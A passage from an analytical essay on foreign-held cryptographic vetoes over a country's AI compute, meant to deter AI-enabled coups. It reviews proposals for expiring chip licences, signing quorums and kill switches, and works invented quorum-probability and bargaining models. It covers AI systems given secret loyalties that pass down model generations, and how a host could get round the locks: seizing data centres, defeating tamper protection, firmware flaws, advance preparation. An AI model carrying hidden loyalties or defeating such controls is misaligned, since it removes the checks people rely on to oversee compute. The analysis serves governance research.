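# Foreign-Held Vetoes over Domestic AI Compute and the Sovereignty of the Host State

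## What a foreign-held veto over AI compute is meant to prevent

A foreign-held veto over AI compute lets people, firms or governments outside a country stop the AI hardware inside it from running, by withholding an approval that the hardware needs. "AI compute" means the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. Since 2025, a few writers on AI governance have sketched arrangements of this kind. They worry that a government could use the AI hardware on its own soil to take or keep power illegitimately (a "power grab"), and that by then nobody inside the country could stop it. But the same government has an army, and the data centre is within its reach. It might put up with the veto, or it might send in soldiers and have its engineers try to get the hardware running without anyone's permission.

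### A coup that needs few people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this constraint. They mean systems that beat top human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, which were well beyond anything available when they wrote in April 2025. With such systems, a leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey him alone. An executive at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which each generation of AI could pass on to the next. A few people could also keep the best systems to themselves and use them to out-plan everyone else. These routes can reinforce one another. For example, a president with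 sole access to a superhuman political adviser could ask it how to get obedient robots into the army.

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup works by making soldiers expect it to work. Nobody wants to fight on the losing side, so a plotter with a tenth of the army can win if each of the other soldiers believes the rest have already joined. Similarly, a plotter with the secret loyalty of a tenth of an automated army could win if the other machines do nothing in a crisis. Davidson also mentions that officers in Ghana took power and later handed it back because so much of society would not cooperate with them. Capable enough AI could replace the people who refused.

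In an executive coup, the kind that matters most here, a leader already in office removes the checks on his own power by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades before it became authoritarian. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, but he thinks they look much less robust to executive coups, which are slower.

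When the interviewer pressed him for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the figure "very made up". He reasoned that a couple of the necessary steps might have a 40% chance each, which multiplies to 16%, then wondered whether to go higher because the attempt could come from a company or from the executive. The estimate deserves only the weight of a guess by someone who has thought about the risk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their unreleased systems internally, makes the same core claim that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, while one with highly advanced AI might need only a small group. The two sources agree in their arguments, but nobody has observed such a coup.

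AI workers need compute. As long as they run in large data centres, anyone who can shut down those data centres can stop the whole workforce. A veto over compute is less effective in some scenarios. Robots that carry their own chips might keep working after the data centre shuts down. In an executive coup, there may be no single day on which outsiders can see that the president has crossed the line, and Davidson himself calls the endpoint fuzzy.

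### Why look abroad for keyholders

Suppose a country called Norland has one large data centre, whose chips run only while they hold a valid licence. Each licence is an *expiring licence*, a signed permission that lapses after a set period, here thirty days. When it lapses, the chips stop or run very slowly. Five *keyholders* hold the cryptographic keys that sign it: Norland's supreme court and the regulators of four other countries. Any three can sign, which is a *quorum* of 3 of 5, so three refusals block a licence. In general, if k of n keyholders must approve, n − k + 1 refusals block. Norland is the *host state*, and whoever governs it is the host government.

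Suppose the president of Norland cancels an election, and three of the foreign regulators decline to sign the next licence. The chips stop within thirty days. The regulators' power to stop them by withholding a signature is the *foreign-held veto*. A *kill switch*, by contrast, requires someone to act, and it stops running hardware at once. The president may respond with *seizure*, which means taking physical control of the data centre against the keyholders' will, but the chips will have at most thirty days left on their licence. To keep using the compute, he must also *rebuild*, either by defeating the lock or by installing other hardware that has none. The veto's value depends heavily on how long that takes.

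Giving all five keys to people in Norland would be risky because an executive coup consists largely of replacing or intimidating people like these. A president can appoint new judges, arrest a regulator, or threaten a company that depends on his government for contracts and permits. Davidson thinks that if there are only a few AI companies, they could be in a weak position when the executive demands AI without safeguards. In their report for Forethought, he and his co-authors concede a real risk that a powerful leader would remove many of the protections they recommend. They still think the protections are worth having, because one person acting alone cannot remove some of them, such as contract terms that an AI company enforces technically, and because many leaders may be opportunists who would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance.

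Most of their recommendations are domestic: rules for how AI systems behave, audits for secret loyalties, oversight by legislatures and courts, and several competing suppliers. They also suggest that countries share decisions through agreements like the Quebec Agreement, the wartime accord in which Britain and the United States each promised not to use the atomic bomb against third parties without the other's consent. They would like allied nations to help oversee any single national AI project. An appendix recommends remote off-switches for autonomous weapons, under human control, but they do not propose giving foreigners control of a country's data centres.

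Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if several governments share control of the most powerful AI project, the others can oppose any one of them that turns authoritarian. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) A related statistical argument is that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. As an invented example, suppose each of nine leaders independently had a one-in-ten chance of wanting to be an autocrat. The chance that five or more of them did would be about one in a thousand. In practice the chances may not be independent, because democracies can slide towards authoritarianism at the same time and for the same reasons. The case for shared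 control also assumes that the other governments would have some means of making their opposition effective.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most concrete proposal for doing this is in the philosopher William MacAskill's research note for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). He proposes a single international project to build AGI, with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would agree to train no frontier models outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone, but major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement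 of two thirds of the founders.

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all of them. The project would also encrypt its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone with enough chips can run) and give each founder part of what is needed to decrypt them. If this proves technically feasible, decryption would require two thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block it. The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but it would need five other founders to decrypt the weights.

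MacAskill says both devices are meant to guard against defection by the United States, such as taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. In terms of the Norland example, the United States is the host state and the event he fears is seizure.

MacAskill does not settle who could throw the switch. If all nine founders had to act together, the United States could block a shutdown by refusing to take part, so the switch would be no guard against it. If any one founder could act alone, New Zealand could halt the whole project over a quarrel unrelated to a coup. A sensible rule presumably lies between those extremes, but the purpose he gives requires that some group of founders without the United States be able to use the switch. Nor does he discuss what the United States might do after a shutdown, though his list of founders is relevant. He suggests that the chip-supplying countries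 could get the United States to join by threatening to withhold chips and chip-making machines. The same threat would presumably work against a government trying to rebuild after a seizure, as long as it still needed foreign machines.

The footnotes in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, substantially qualify the proposal. The footnote on kill switches begins, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." MacAskill then offers a milder variant, which he credits to Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own chips at any time if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. A defecting host would then lose only part of its compute. Another footnote suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, an established method of splitting a secret among several holders, for the weights. In a third, MacAskill says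 he has become more hesitant about having an international project at all since first writing the note.

He calls this work in progress, from a line of research he does not plan to pursue, and expects to be wrong on the specifics. The draft treaty in his appendix keeps the even division of compute between the United States and the other founders but has no clause on kill switches or encrypting weights, so the most detailed proposal available is a few lines in a table.

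The foreign veto is also partly meant to make safe a concentration of power that the plan itself would create. The coup report advises against putting AI development into one project unless other risks demand it, because a single project makes a coup easier. MacAskill wants something close to a monopoly so that its members can slow down at critical moments, but he counts concentration of power among his main hesitations.

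His model is Intelsat, the international organisation set up in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. MacAskill and Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5%, which required some European support. On some questions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days of deadlock, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%. This is decent evidence that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its vote in a technology it leads, but much weaker evidence that it would let foreigners switch off equipment on its own territory, which Intelsat's voting rules did not involve.

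Two other works describe similar ideas. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers private companies with shareholders worldwide. He would spread their data centres across several countries to make expropriation harder, and notes that if the United States broke its promises, other governments could, as a last resort, seize the assets in their territory. He adds in a parenthesis that several parties might jointly hold the power to disable critical AI hardware remotely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes tamper-proof chips whose operating rules could be set by anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states".

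### Protection or provocation

The case that a veto protects starts from the fact that the host government cannot arrest or dismiss keyholders who live somewhere else. If rebuilding would take a long time, a leader planning a power grab has to reckon with losing his AI workforce just when he needs it, and an opportunist may never begin. The veto need not survive every possible attack to be useful in this way. It only has to make the attempt look like a bad bet. There might be a further benefit if Singh is right about coups, since a public refusal by several foreign governments would make it harder for the plotter to look like the inevitable winner. (That last step is conjecture.)

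On the other view, the veto gives the host government a reason to do what it is meant to prevent. A government that knows foreigners can switch off its most valuable infrastructure has a motive to take control early, while things are calm, or to build a second set of data centres with no locks. Even a legitimate government might fear blackmail or a keyholder who changes sides, and a would-be autocrat could present seizure as national self-defence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI through its chips, warns that remote disablement would concentrate power in the few states that produce chips, chiefly the United States, and that importing states will resist it. In that case the United States holds the switch and other countries are the hosts, the reverse of MacAskill's arrangement. The prediction that hosts will resist is much the same in both cases,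 but it remains unproven.

Many hosts already live with a softer form of foreign leverage. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States to see how often the operator's nationality could expose them to foreign legal authority. They conclude that building data centres at home does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign companies run them, and that the United States could regulate compute abroad through such operators. Hosts that tolerate this dependence may still object to a cryptographic veto, which would be both more protective and more alarming to the host because it would be harder to override. A government in a crisis can give orders to an operator's local staff, but no order can produce a missing signature.

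The central question is whether a foreign-held veto would protect people from the host government or only provoke that government to seize the hardware and rebuild. Nobody is known to operate such a system. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the technical, institutional and legal capability for a broader "off-switch" for AI development still has to be built, according to openparliament.ca. No direct experiment seems to exist either, so the evidence has to be indirect. Engineering studies can show what a lock might withstand, and bargaining models can show when a calculating government would submit, seize or rebuild, but neither observes a real government making the choice. The key that anchors the internet's name system has keyholders from many countries, and some states have lived with foreign control on their soil, as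 Turkey has with American weapons at Incirlik, but name records and bombs are imperfect comparisons for hardware on which a whole economy might depend. Statistical studies of how foreign states react to coups bear on whether keyholders would refuse, and the recorded objections of governments and scholars bear on whether hosts would consent, but hardly any of this material concerns a lock on AI chips.

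## Engineering studies of what keys and chips can enforce

Engineers have worked out in some detail how an AI chip could check that the right people have approved its work, and what should happen if they have not. They know much less about whether these controls would withstand a government that has soldiers in the data center and wants to bypass them.

### How an approval would work

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early account of what they call multiparty control. Chips would begin a very large AI job only after several parties had all signed it cryptographically. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised arming of a nuclear weapon. They call the idea speculative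 and think perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

Three companion papers from 2025 fill in much of the design, which is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives an overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers how states might use it. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor", which would monitor everything that goes into and out of the chip and could stop the chip from working.

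Suppose the keyholders in the invented case of Norland want to change the rules on the data centre's chips, which are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level software that runs it. Someone drafts a new version, and each keyholder who agrees with it signs it with a private key. The data centre's operator loads the new firmware and the signatures. The guarantee processor computes a short fingerprint of the file and checks each signature against a list of public keys that the manufacturer installed during assembly. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and counts each keyholder only once. If the count reaches k, it accepts the update. Otherwise it keeps the old version. Each update also sets its own lifetime, for example three months, and the chip locks if no new version arrives in that time.

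Phones and laptops already do something similar when they check that an update comes from the manufacturer. The new parts are the need for several signers, who may distrust one another, and the lock at the end.

An operating licence goes through the same kind of check, but it contains only permission to keep running and, if the keyholders wish, the oldest firmware version they will allow. It can arrive by any channel, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a data centre with no internet connection could still receive its licences.

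Keyholders could sign individual workloads, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, or new rules, or a general licence. The general licence looks best suited to stopping a power grab. Anyone voting on a workload needs to know what it is, and Sastry and colleagues worry that the details may be commercially sensitive. They hope that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without disclosing the data behind it, might help. But even an accurate technical description of a workload would not reveal that the president is using the results to decide which judges to arrest. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious use often depends on what people do with the results of a computation, which the chip cannot detect. Keyholders would therefore have to monitor the president's conduct rather than the chips.

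The overview paper also gives a reason for preferring an expiring licence to a kill switch. The owner of a chip ultimately controls what information reaches it, so the owner can block a "stop" order, but gains nothing by blocking a licence the chip needs to keep running. If this is right, the kill switches in MacAskill's proposal would have to work as expiring licences to be reliable against an unwilling host.

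### All the approvers, or only some

Aarne and Petrie recommend a basic arrangement in which every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign any new rules. The rules lapse after a set time, but a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend them if the whole group cannot agree on new ones.

They want unanimity for new rules because it makes it hard for one political camp to use the system against another. But because nothing passes without every approver's signature, the approver least worried about a risk decides how strict the rules on it will be. Agreement also takes longer in a larger group, which is a problem when the technology changes quickly.

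The obvious alternative is a vote in which k of n members must approve. A large enough majority could then target one country, for instance by passing a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly there. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules on their own. But they also note that power over a single state might be good if the worry is concentration of power, and that states might agree to it if they were unsure which of them would be targeted. This argument is quite close to the case for a foreign-held veto. It is less persuasive for a state that already hosts most of the compute, which can be fairly sure it would be the target.

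Lifetimes also create a risk that a single approver could demand concessions from the others, because if all approvers must sign and one refuses, every chip eventually locks. In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie consider, an approver has secretly freed its own chips from the lock and, by refusing to sign, would shut down everyone's compute except its own.

Letting a majority extend the old rules removes most of this danger. In a group of three blocs, two are a majority and can still make demands of the third. If an extension needs too few signatures, some approvers could publicly agree to tighter rules while privately extending the looser ones for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version they are running, or that the devices holding the keys could number every signature, so that nobody can sign two conflicting permissions. They leave the details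 to further research.

For Norland, the majority extension seriously weakens the veto. The president only needs the chips to keep running, and an extension of the old rules does that. If new rules require five signatures but an extension requires three, he needs only three. More generally, the strength of the veto depends on the smallest number of signatures that will keep the chips running by any route.

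Aarne and Petrie also raise the possibility that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so nobody's chips would stop unless all of those states agreed. This would protect users very well against foreign pressure, but it would not restrain a president whose own government could issue the licence.

The rules for changing the system carry a similar risk. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to alter the list of keyholders or the number of signatures required, and suggest that changes to the whole system might need a supermajority. Under a foreign-held veto, the threshold for such changes should be at least as high as the one for an ordinary renewal. Otherwise a president with barely enough signatures to renew his licence might use them to remove the keyholders who had opposed him.

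Not everyone would see the hostage problem as a defect. Aarne and Petrie discuss "embracing" the veto, on the grounds that AI development might affect all of humanity and should perhaps need the consent of every major stakeholder. Sastry and colleagues are more doubtful. They think multiparty control could spread power by making it harder for one actor to go ahead alone, but could also give enormous power to each party with a veto. They note that giving many stakeholders a veto has sometimes blocked desirable progress, including towards the aims of the people who set up the vetoes.

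### How much the quorum matters

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are five keys. Two are held in Norland by people the president controls, who always sign, and three are held abroad. During a power grab, each foreign keyholder would refuse to renew the licence with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others.

If the licence needs three signatures, the president needs only one willing foreigner, so the block succeeds only if all three foreigners refuse. The chance of that is 0.7³, or about 34%. If the licence needs four signatures, at least two foreigners must refuse to block it, and the chance is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or about 78%. If it needs all five, one refusal is enough, and the chance is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

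Legitimate work can also stall when nobody objects to an ordinary renewal, because foreign keyholders may be unavailable, for example through illness or a lost key. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, the same reasoning gives the chance that this happens.

| Signatures needed (of 5) | Power grab blocked, foreign holders independent | Ordinary renewal stalls | Power grab blocked, foreign holders under one government |
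|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 0.01% | 70% |
| 4 | 78% | 0.7% | 70% |
| 5 | 97% | 14% | 70% |

On these numbers a quorum of four looks best. It gives up 19 percentage points of protection compared with unanimity, but it stalls fewer than one renewal in a hundred instead of about one in seven. The difference grows with more frequent renewals. If absences are independent from one renewal to the next, four renewals a year would produce at least one stall in 46% of years under unanimity, against 3% under a quorum of four. With monthly renewals the figures are 84% and 8%. Keyholders could avoid many of these stalls by signing some weeks before the old licence runs out, leaving time to find anyone who is missing.

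The last column of the table shows the case where all three foreign keyholders answer to the same government. They then refuse or sign together, and the block succeeds 70% of the time whatever the quorum. Common control therefore raises the chance of a block under the weakest quorum and lowers it under the strictest. If one government controls two of the foreign keys and a second controls the third, the chances of a block under the three quorums are 49%, 70% and 91%. The number of keys thus matters much less than the number of governments that decide independently. Allies who consult each other before deciding would presumably fall in between.

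Putting all the foreign keys under one government also fully restores the hostage problem, since that government could stop Norland's compute by itself under any of the three quorums. If a single office kept all three keys, one absence would make them all unavailable, and ordinary work would stall 5% of the time even if the licence needed only three signatures.

When a licence needs four of five signatures, any two keyholders can block it, so the president can also block licences through the two domestic keyholders. If keyholders issue licences chip by chip, he could switch off the chips of a company that had crossed him without sending anyone to its premises. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in licences issued by the local government, which would gain substantially more power over individual users. Since the domestic keyholders in this example always sign for the president, removing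 their keys and requiring two of the three foreign signatures would leave the odds in the table unchanged and take away his power to block licences. But Norland might never accept an arrangement in which it held no keys, and a domestic keyholder brave enough to refuse him would add some protection.

The result of the example depends heavily on the figure of 0.7, and engineering studies cannot provide a better one. If a foreign government likes the president or depends on him, the chance that it refuses may be close to zero.

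### What happens after a refusal

When the foreign keyholders refuse to sign a new licence, the chips keep working until the current one expires, because the keyholders have no reliable way to recall it. Petrie and Aarne point out that if devices need a new licence every three months, their operator can ignore a change in the rules for up to three months. The host may likewise have up to three months of full use after a foreign keyholder's refusal.

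Because the president chooses when to act, he could cancel the election the day after a renewal and have almost the full three months before the licence expires. A crisis at a random moment would leave six weeks on average. A military coup might take only a few days, so a three-month licence would barely affect the plotters while they were taking power, though it might affect whether they could keep it. An executive coup that takes years would span many renewals, though perhaps without a clear moment to refuse one.

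Shorter licences reduce the delay. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first firmware versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly, and that later versions could last longer. The lifetime is written into each update, so the approvers can change it from one update to the next. Very frequent renewals would burden operators, particularly those who keep their data centres off the internet for security. To ease this burden, Aarne and Petrie propose a data diode, a link that physically lets data travel in only one direction, so that licences can come in and nothing can leak out. Keyholders could also stagger the renewal dates. If a third of Norland's chips came up for renewal each month, the president would start to lose compute within a month whenever he acted.

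A licence's length is also only as trustworthy as the device's timekeeping. Petrie and Aarne would measure that length with a secure clock or by counting the chip's operating cycles, but only a clock makes a licence end on a fixed date.

MacAskill's plan to split the key to a model's encrypted weights among governments works differently, because the governments would have to use the key only once. Until they do, they can refuse and leave the host with a file it cannot read. Once they combine their shares and the host has a readable copy, it can run the model on any suitable chips, and no later refusal will get the weights back. A president who seizes power with the help of a model already in daily use would be acting after the weights had been decrypted.

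A host might be able to use a model without ever receiving a readable copy of its weights. The overview paper describes encrypting weights before they leave a FlexHEG device so that only particular other FlexHEG devices can decrypt them. This encryption alone does not give the keyholders a veto. Aarne and Petrie value it partly because a leading state could use it to share a model that it could not later take away. To keep a veto, the keyholders would need to combine the encryption with a licence on the chips that run the model.

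Weight secrecy and licence enforcement also fail differently. Aarne and Petrie estimate that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, but many to break the rules on a large scale. A single extraction therefore ends the weights' secrecy permanently. An attacker evading the licence has to compromise enough chips to be useful, which could take much longer unless all the chips share the same flaw.

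### Computation that nobody can switch off

A veto that stopped all computation on the chips would also stop hospitals, banks and weather forecasts if they depended on those chips. The FlexHEG papers therefore discuss a baseline ruleset, a restricted mode that the chips fall back to when a licence or a set of rules expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares this ruleset to a bill of rights. The ruleset could permit any computation on a small group of chips with a limited connection to the outside, as well as particular jobs that the authorities had irrevocably signed as safe, such as running one approved model with its safeguards in place.

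This would probably make a veto easier for a host to accept, since the host would know the worst that foreigners could do to it. It might also make the veto easier to use, since foreign officials may well be unwilling to withhold a signature if they know that doing so will shut down a hospital.

Aarne and Petrie are mainly concerned with the *development* of dangerous AI. In the version they find most feasible, keyholders could veto the chips used for research, while the chips that serve existing models would keep running under the baseline. But a government in the middle of a power grab can do without next year's model, while it needs the current one to keep replacing officials and soldiers. If the keyholders have irrevocably approved that model as safe, the baseline protects this use as well as its use in hospitals. To prevent this, the baseline would have to be limited mostly by scale,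 with enough computation for essential services but too little to run a state. Nobody seems to have worked out where that limit would be.

Petrie and Aarne see two further problems with the baseline. If the permitted level is too high, the licence has little force, and if it is too low, the baseline is of almost no use. Also, because nobody can revoke the baseline, nobody can force users to install a correction if it contains a mistake. Petrie and Aarne think that early versions of the technology would probably have no baseline, in which case the first hosts would face a veto over all use of the chips.

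### Whether the lock would hold

All of this assumes that a chip without a valid licence stays locked. A state that holds the chips, employs good engineers and has no need to hide its work may be able to defeat the lock, and none of these papers shows otherwise.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish two standards of protection. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows that someone has interfered with it. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure detects the interference and permanently disables the chip before the intruder can bypass the rules or extract its secret keys. They consider a tamper-evident enclosure enough for verifying what a chip has done, because it deters anyone who fears being caught. They want a tamper-responsive one to guarantee what a chip will do in future, because some attackers do not mind being detected.

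*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 survey, treats tamper evidence as the right standard for governing AI hardware in general. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to ensure that they would notice any diversion of nuclear material, rather than make diversion physically impossible. The survey accepts that a state with specialised laboratories could defeat the protection on individual chips, but doubts that even such a state could afford to do so on thousands of them. On this view, the protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and make cheating by states detectable.

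That standard is reasonable for a treaty between states that want to be seen to comply, but it is much less reassuring against seizure. If a president has sent troops into a data centre, the seizure is already public and a broken seal reveals nothing new. Tamper evidence could still help earlier, if inspectors found that the government had been secretly practising on a few chips. Having to work chip by chip would also slow the president down, perhaps for long enough to matter. But Aarne and Petrie think it difficult to rule out a software or firmware flaw that would let an attacker free large numbers of chips very quickly, in which case the delay might be short.

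Tamper response fits the threat better but is the part furthest from ready. Petrie and Aarne outline a research programme of four projects costing between $10 million and $100 million. One would develop a tamper-evident enclosure, which they think could be in use within one to three years. The other three cover the guarantee processor and ways to record and check what the chips compute, with the most ambitious research devoted to recording. They suggest leaving an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state to a separate project, if promising approaches emerge, and note that governments with classified knowledge might be better placed to judge whether it is feasible. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning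 and policy. They describe chips that work only with a licence, and list robust protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the open challenges.

Even a tamper response that worked perfectly would permanently disable the chip, and a later democratic government would have to buy a new one. An expired licence is reversible, because the keyholders can sign again the day after the president resigns. A false alarm during maintenance would also destroy the chip, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare.

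Who builds the lock also matters. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs might each design the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would try to make them impossible for the other to open. Aarne and Petrie would not do this with the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in the licensing system could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in ways the other had never agreed to. Hosts already worry about secret kill switches in imported chips. When the host is the United States, as in MacAskill's plan, the problem is presumably reversed. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the government that the lock is meant to restrain might be able to call on the people who know the lock best to help open it.

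The survey rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Hardware off-switches are rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs is rated "speculative", and the survey reported no known prototype as of April 2026. It lists several unanswered questions about this kind of control, including how to look after the keys, what to do when a signatory fails to respond, and who should choose the signatories. Remote disablement is rated "requires R&D" for its engineering and "speculative" for its politics because of objections about sovereignty.

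These ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and where sources disagreed he took the more cautious view. They may be a little harsh on multiparty control. Checking several signatures is not much harder than checking one, as Petrie and Aarne's short outline of the procedure shows, and some of what a licence needs already exists. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can verify signed firmware and prove its identity to a remote party. Intel sells a product that unlocks features already present on its processors. Researchers at RAND have proposed a scheme that would cut an AI chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A foreign-held veto also depends on the keyholders' institutions and on physical protection, which are much less developed.

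Locked chips would also take years to replace the unlocked ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers might need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Adding parts to existing chips or changing their firmware would be quicker, but the locks would probably be weaker. During the transition, a host would own both locked and unlocked chips. A government that only wanted to run a model it already had could use its unlocked chips for longer than the estimate suggests.

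## Bargaining models of when a host submits, seizes or rebuilds

A lock that engineers can eventually break may still stop a power grab if breaking it would take so long or cost so much that the president decides not to try. Economists and political scientists study such choices with simple models in which each side does what it expects will benefit it most. No published model seems to cover a host government and its foreign keyholders. The model below is an illustration, with all numbers invented.

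### The choice after a refusal

Suppose that Norland's compute is worth V a month to the president's plan to stay in power, and that the compute will matter to him for H months. The foreign keyholders have refused to renew the licence, and the chips have stopped. If he submits, he gives up the plan and gets nothing. If he seizes the data centre, he loses C through spending on soldiers and engineers and through foreign retaliation. With probability s, his engineers get the compute running again after T months, which leaves H − T months of use. Seizure is therefore worth s(H − T)V − C on average, and he should seize if s(H − T)V > C.

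Let V = 1, so that one unit is a month of working compute, and let H = 24, s = 0.9 and C = 4. With no veto, the compute would be worth 24 to the host. If rebuilding takes six months, seizure is worth 0.9 × 18 − 4 = 12.2, about half as much, and if it takes eighteen months, only 1.4. If rebuilding takes more than about nineteen and a half months, the host does better to submit.

A president with 1.4 to gain is close to indifferent, and an offer of amnesty or comfortable exile worth 2 to him would make him submit. If he could rebuild in six months, the offer would have to be worth more than 12.2. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes a similar choice in late precolonial west central Africa, where middlemen were so much stronger than producers that they could steal goods more cheaply than they could buy them. The producers still found ways to make trade possible. The ability to seize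 something is therefore not decisive if the stronger side can get more by cooperating.

The result also depends on how long the president needs the compute. If the struggle for power will be over in nine months, a six-month rebuild leaves him three months of use, worth 2.7, and seizure isn't worth its cost of 4. If he is slowly taking over the courts and the legislature and expects to need the compute for five years, seizure is worth 33.8 after that cost, even with an eighteen-month rebuild. The same lock could therefore stop a sudden coup but do little to hinder a slow one.

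T is the time the host needs to rebuild by the faster of two routes, defeating the lock or installing other hardware. Foreign suppliers can slow the host down by withholding chips, but they have little influence over how quickly its engineers unlock the ones it has. The engineering studies give no good estimate of either delay, so T has to remain an unknown. T may also fall over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware controls are practicable only while a few companies and countries make the advanced chips, and that this window is narrowing. The controls most useful for treaties would take years to develop and spread, which may be about as long as the window lasts. A host might get its first well-locked chips just as unlocked ones become easier to buy elsewhere.

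### Preparing for a refusal

The president could prepare before the keyholders refuse by having engineers practise on a few chips, stockpiling parts, or starting work on a data centre with no locks. Suppose this would cut the rebuild time from eighteen months to six. If the keyholders later refuse, his payoff is 12.2 instead of 1.4, a gain of 10.8. If they sign, he has wasted the effort. The expected gain from preparing is therefore 10.8q, where q is the probability that they refuse. If the effort is equivalent to a loss of 5, he prepares only when q is above about 46%. In the earlier quorum example, the foreign keyholders blocked a power grab 34% of the time when the licence needed three signatures and 78% of the time when it needed four, so only the four-signature quorum would have given him a reason to prepare.

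The table shows what his plan is worth to him on average, before he knows whether the keyholders will refuse.

| | Keyholders never refuse | They refuse 30% of the time | They refuse 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation (T = 18) | 24 | 17.2 | 5.9 |
| He prepares at a cost of 5 (T = 6) | 19 | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| An earlier government prepared (T = 6) | 24 | 20.5 | 14.6 |

A credible veto gives some protection here, but it also provokes the president to prepare for a refusal, which undoes part of that protection. When refusal is 80% likely, he prepares and expects a payoff of 9.6. When it is 30% likely, he doesn't prepare and expects 17.2. Whether the remaining protection is enough to stop him depends on what else he has to fear. Suppose he counts the risk of prison as a loss of 8. Facing the 80% veto, he would drop the plan if he couldn't prepare, because his expected payoff would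 be only 5.9, but he goes ahead because preparing raises it to 9.6. If he counted the same risk as a loss of 12, the 80% veto would stop him even with preparation, but the 30% veto still wouldn't.

A government not planning a power grab might also prepare, because keyholders could refuse by mistake or as blackmail. If it puts the chance of that at 5%, preparation is worth about 0.5, far less than its cost of 5. But if the whole economy came to depend on compute, making a month of it worth ten times as much, the same 5% chance would make preparation worth 5.4, more than its cost. The next president might cancel elections, and he would inherit a six-month rebuild time without having paid for it. If refusal were 80% likely, his plan would then be worth 14.6, rather than 9.6 if he had to pay for the preparation himself. Keyholders therefore need to be very likely to refuse during a power grab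 and very unlikely to refuse at any other time. Hosts that trusted them to tell the difference would have little reason to prepare.

The numbers do not include a potentially serious harm. If a private company ran the data centre before soldiers seized it, the seizure would give the president direct control of compute he previously had to ask for. A veto that provoked an early seizure could therefore leave Norland worse off than having no veto.

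### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

A refusal followed by a seizure is wasteful. Even with a six-month rebuild, the president loses about half the value of the compute, and the keyholders are left with a hostile government and no veto. Both sides might prefer almost any settlement that avoided this. The political scientist James Fearon raised the same puzzle about war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that, because fighting harms both sides, two rational states would under broad conditions both prefer some settlement to fighting. An explanation of a war between them must therefore show why they couldn't reach one, and Fearon finds two convincing reasons.

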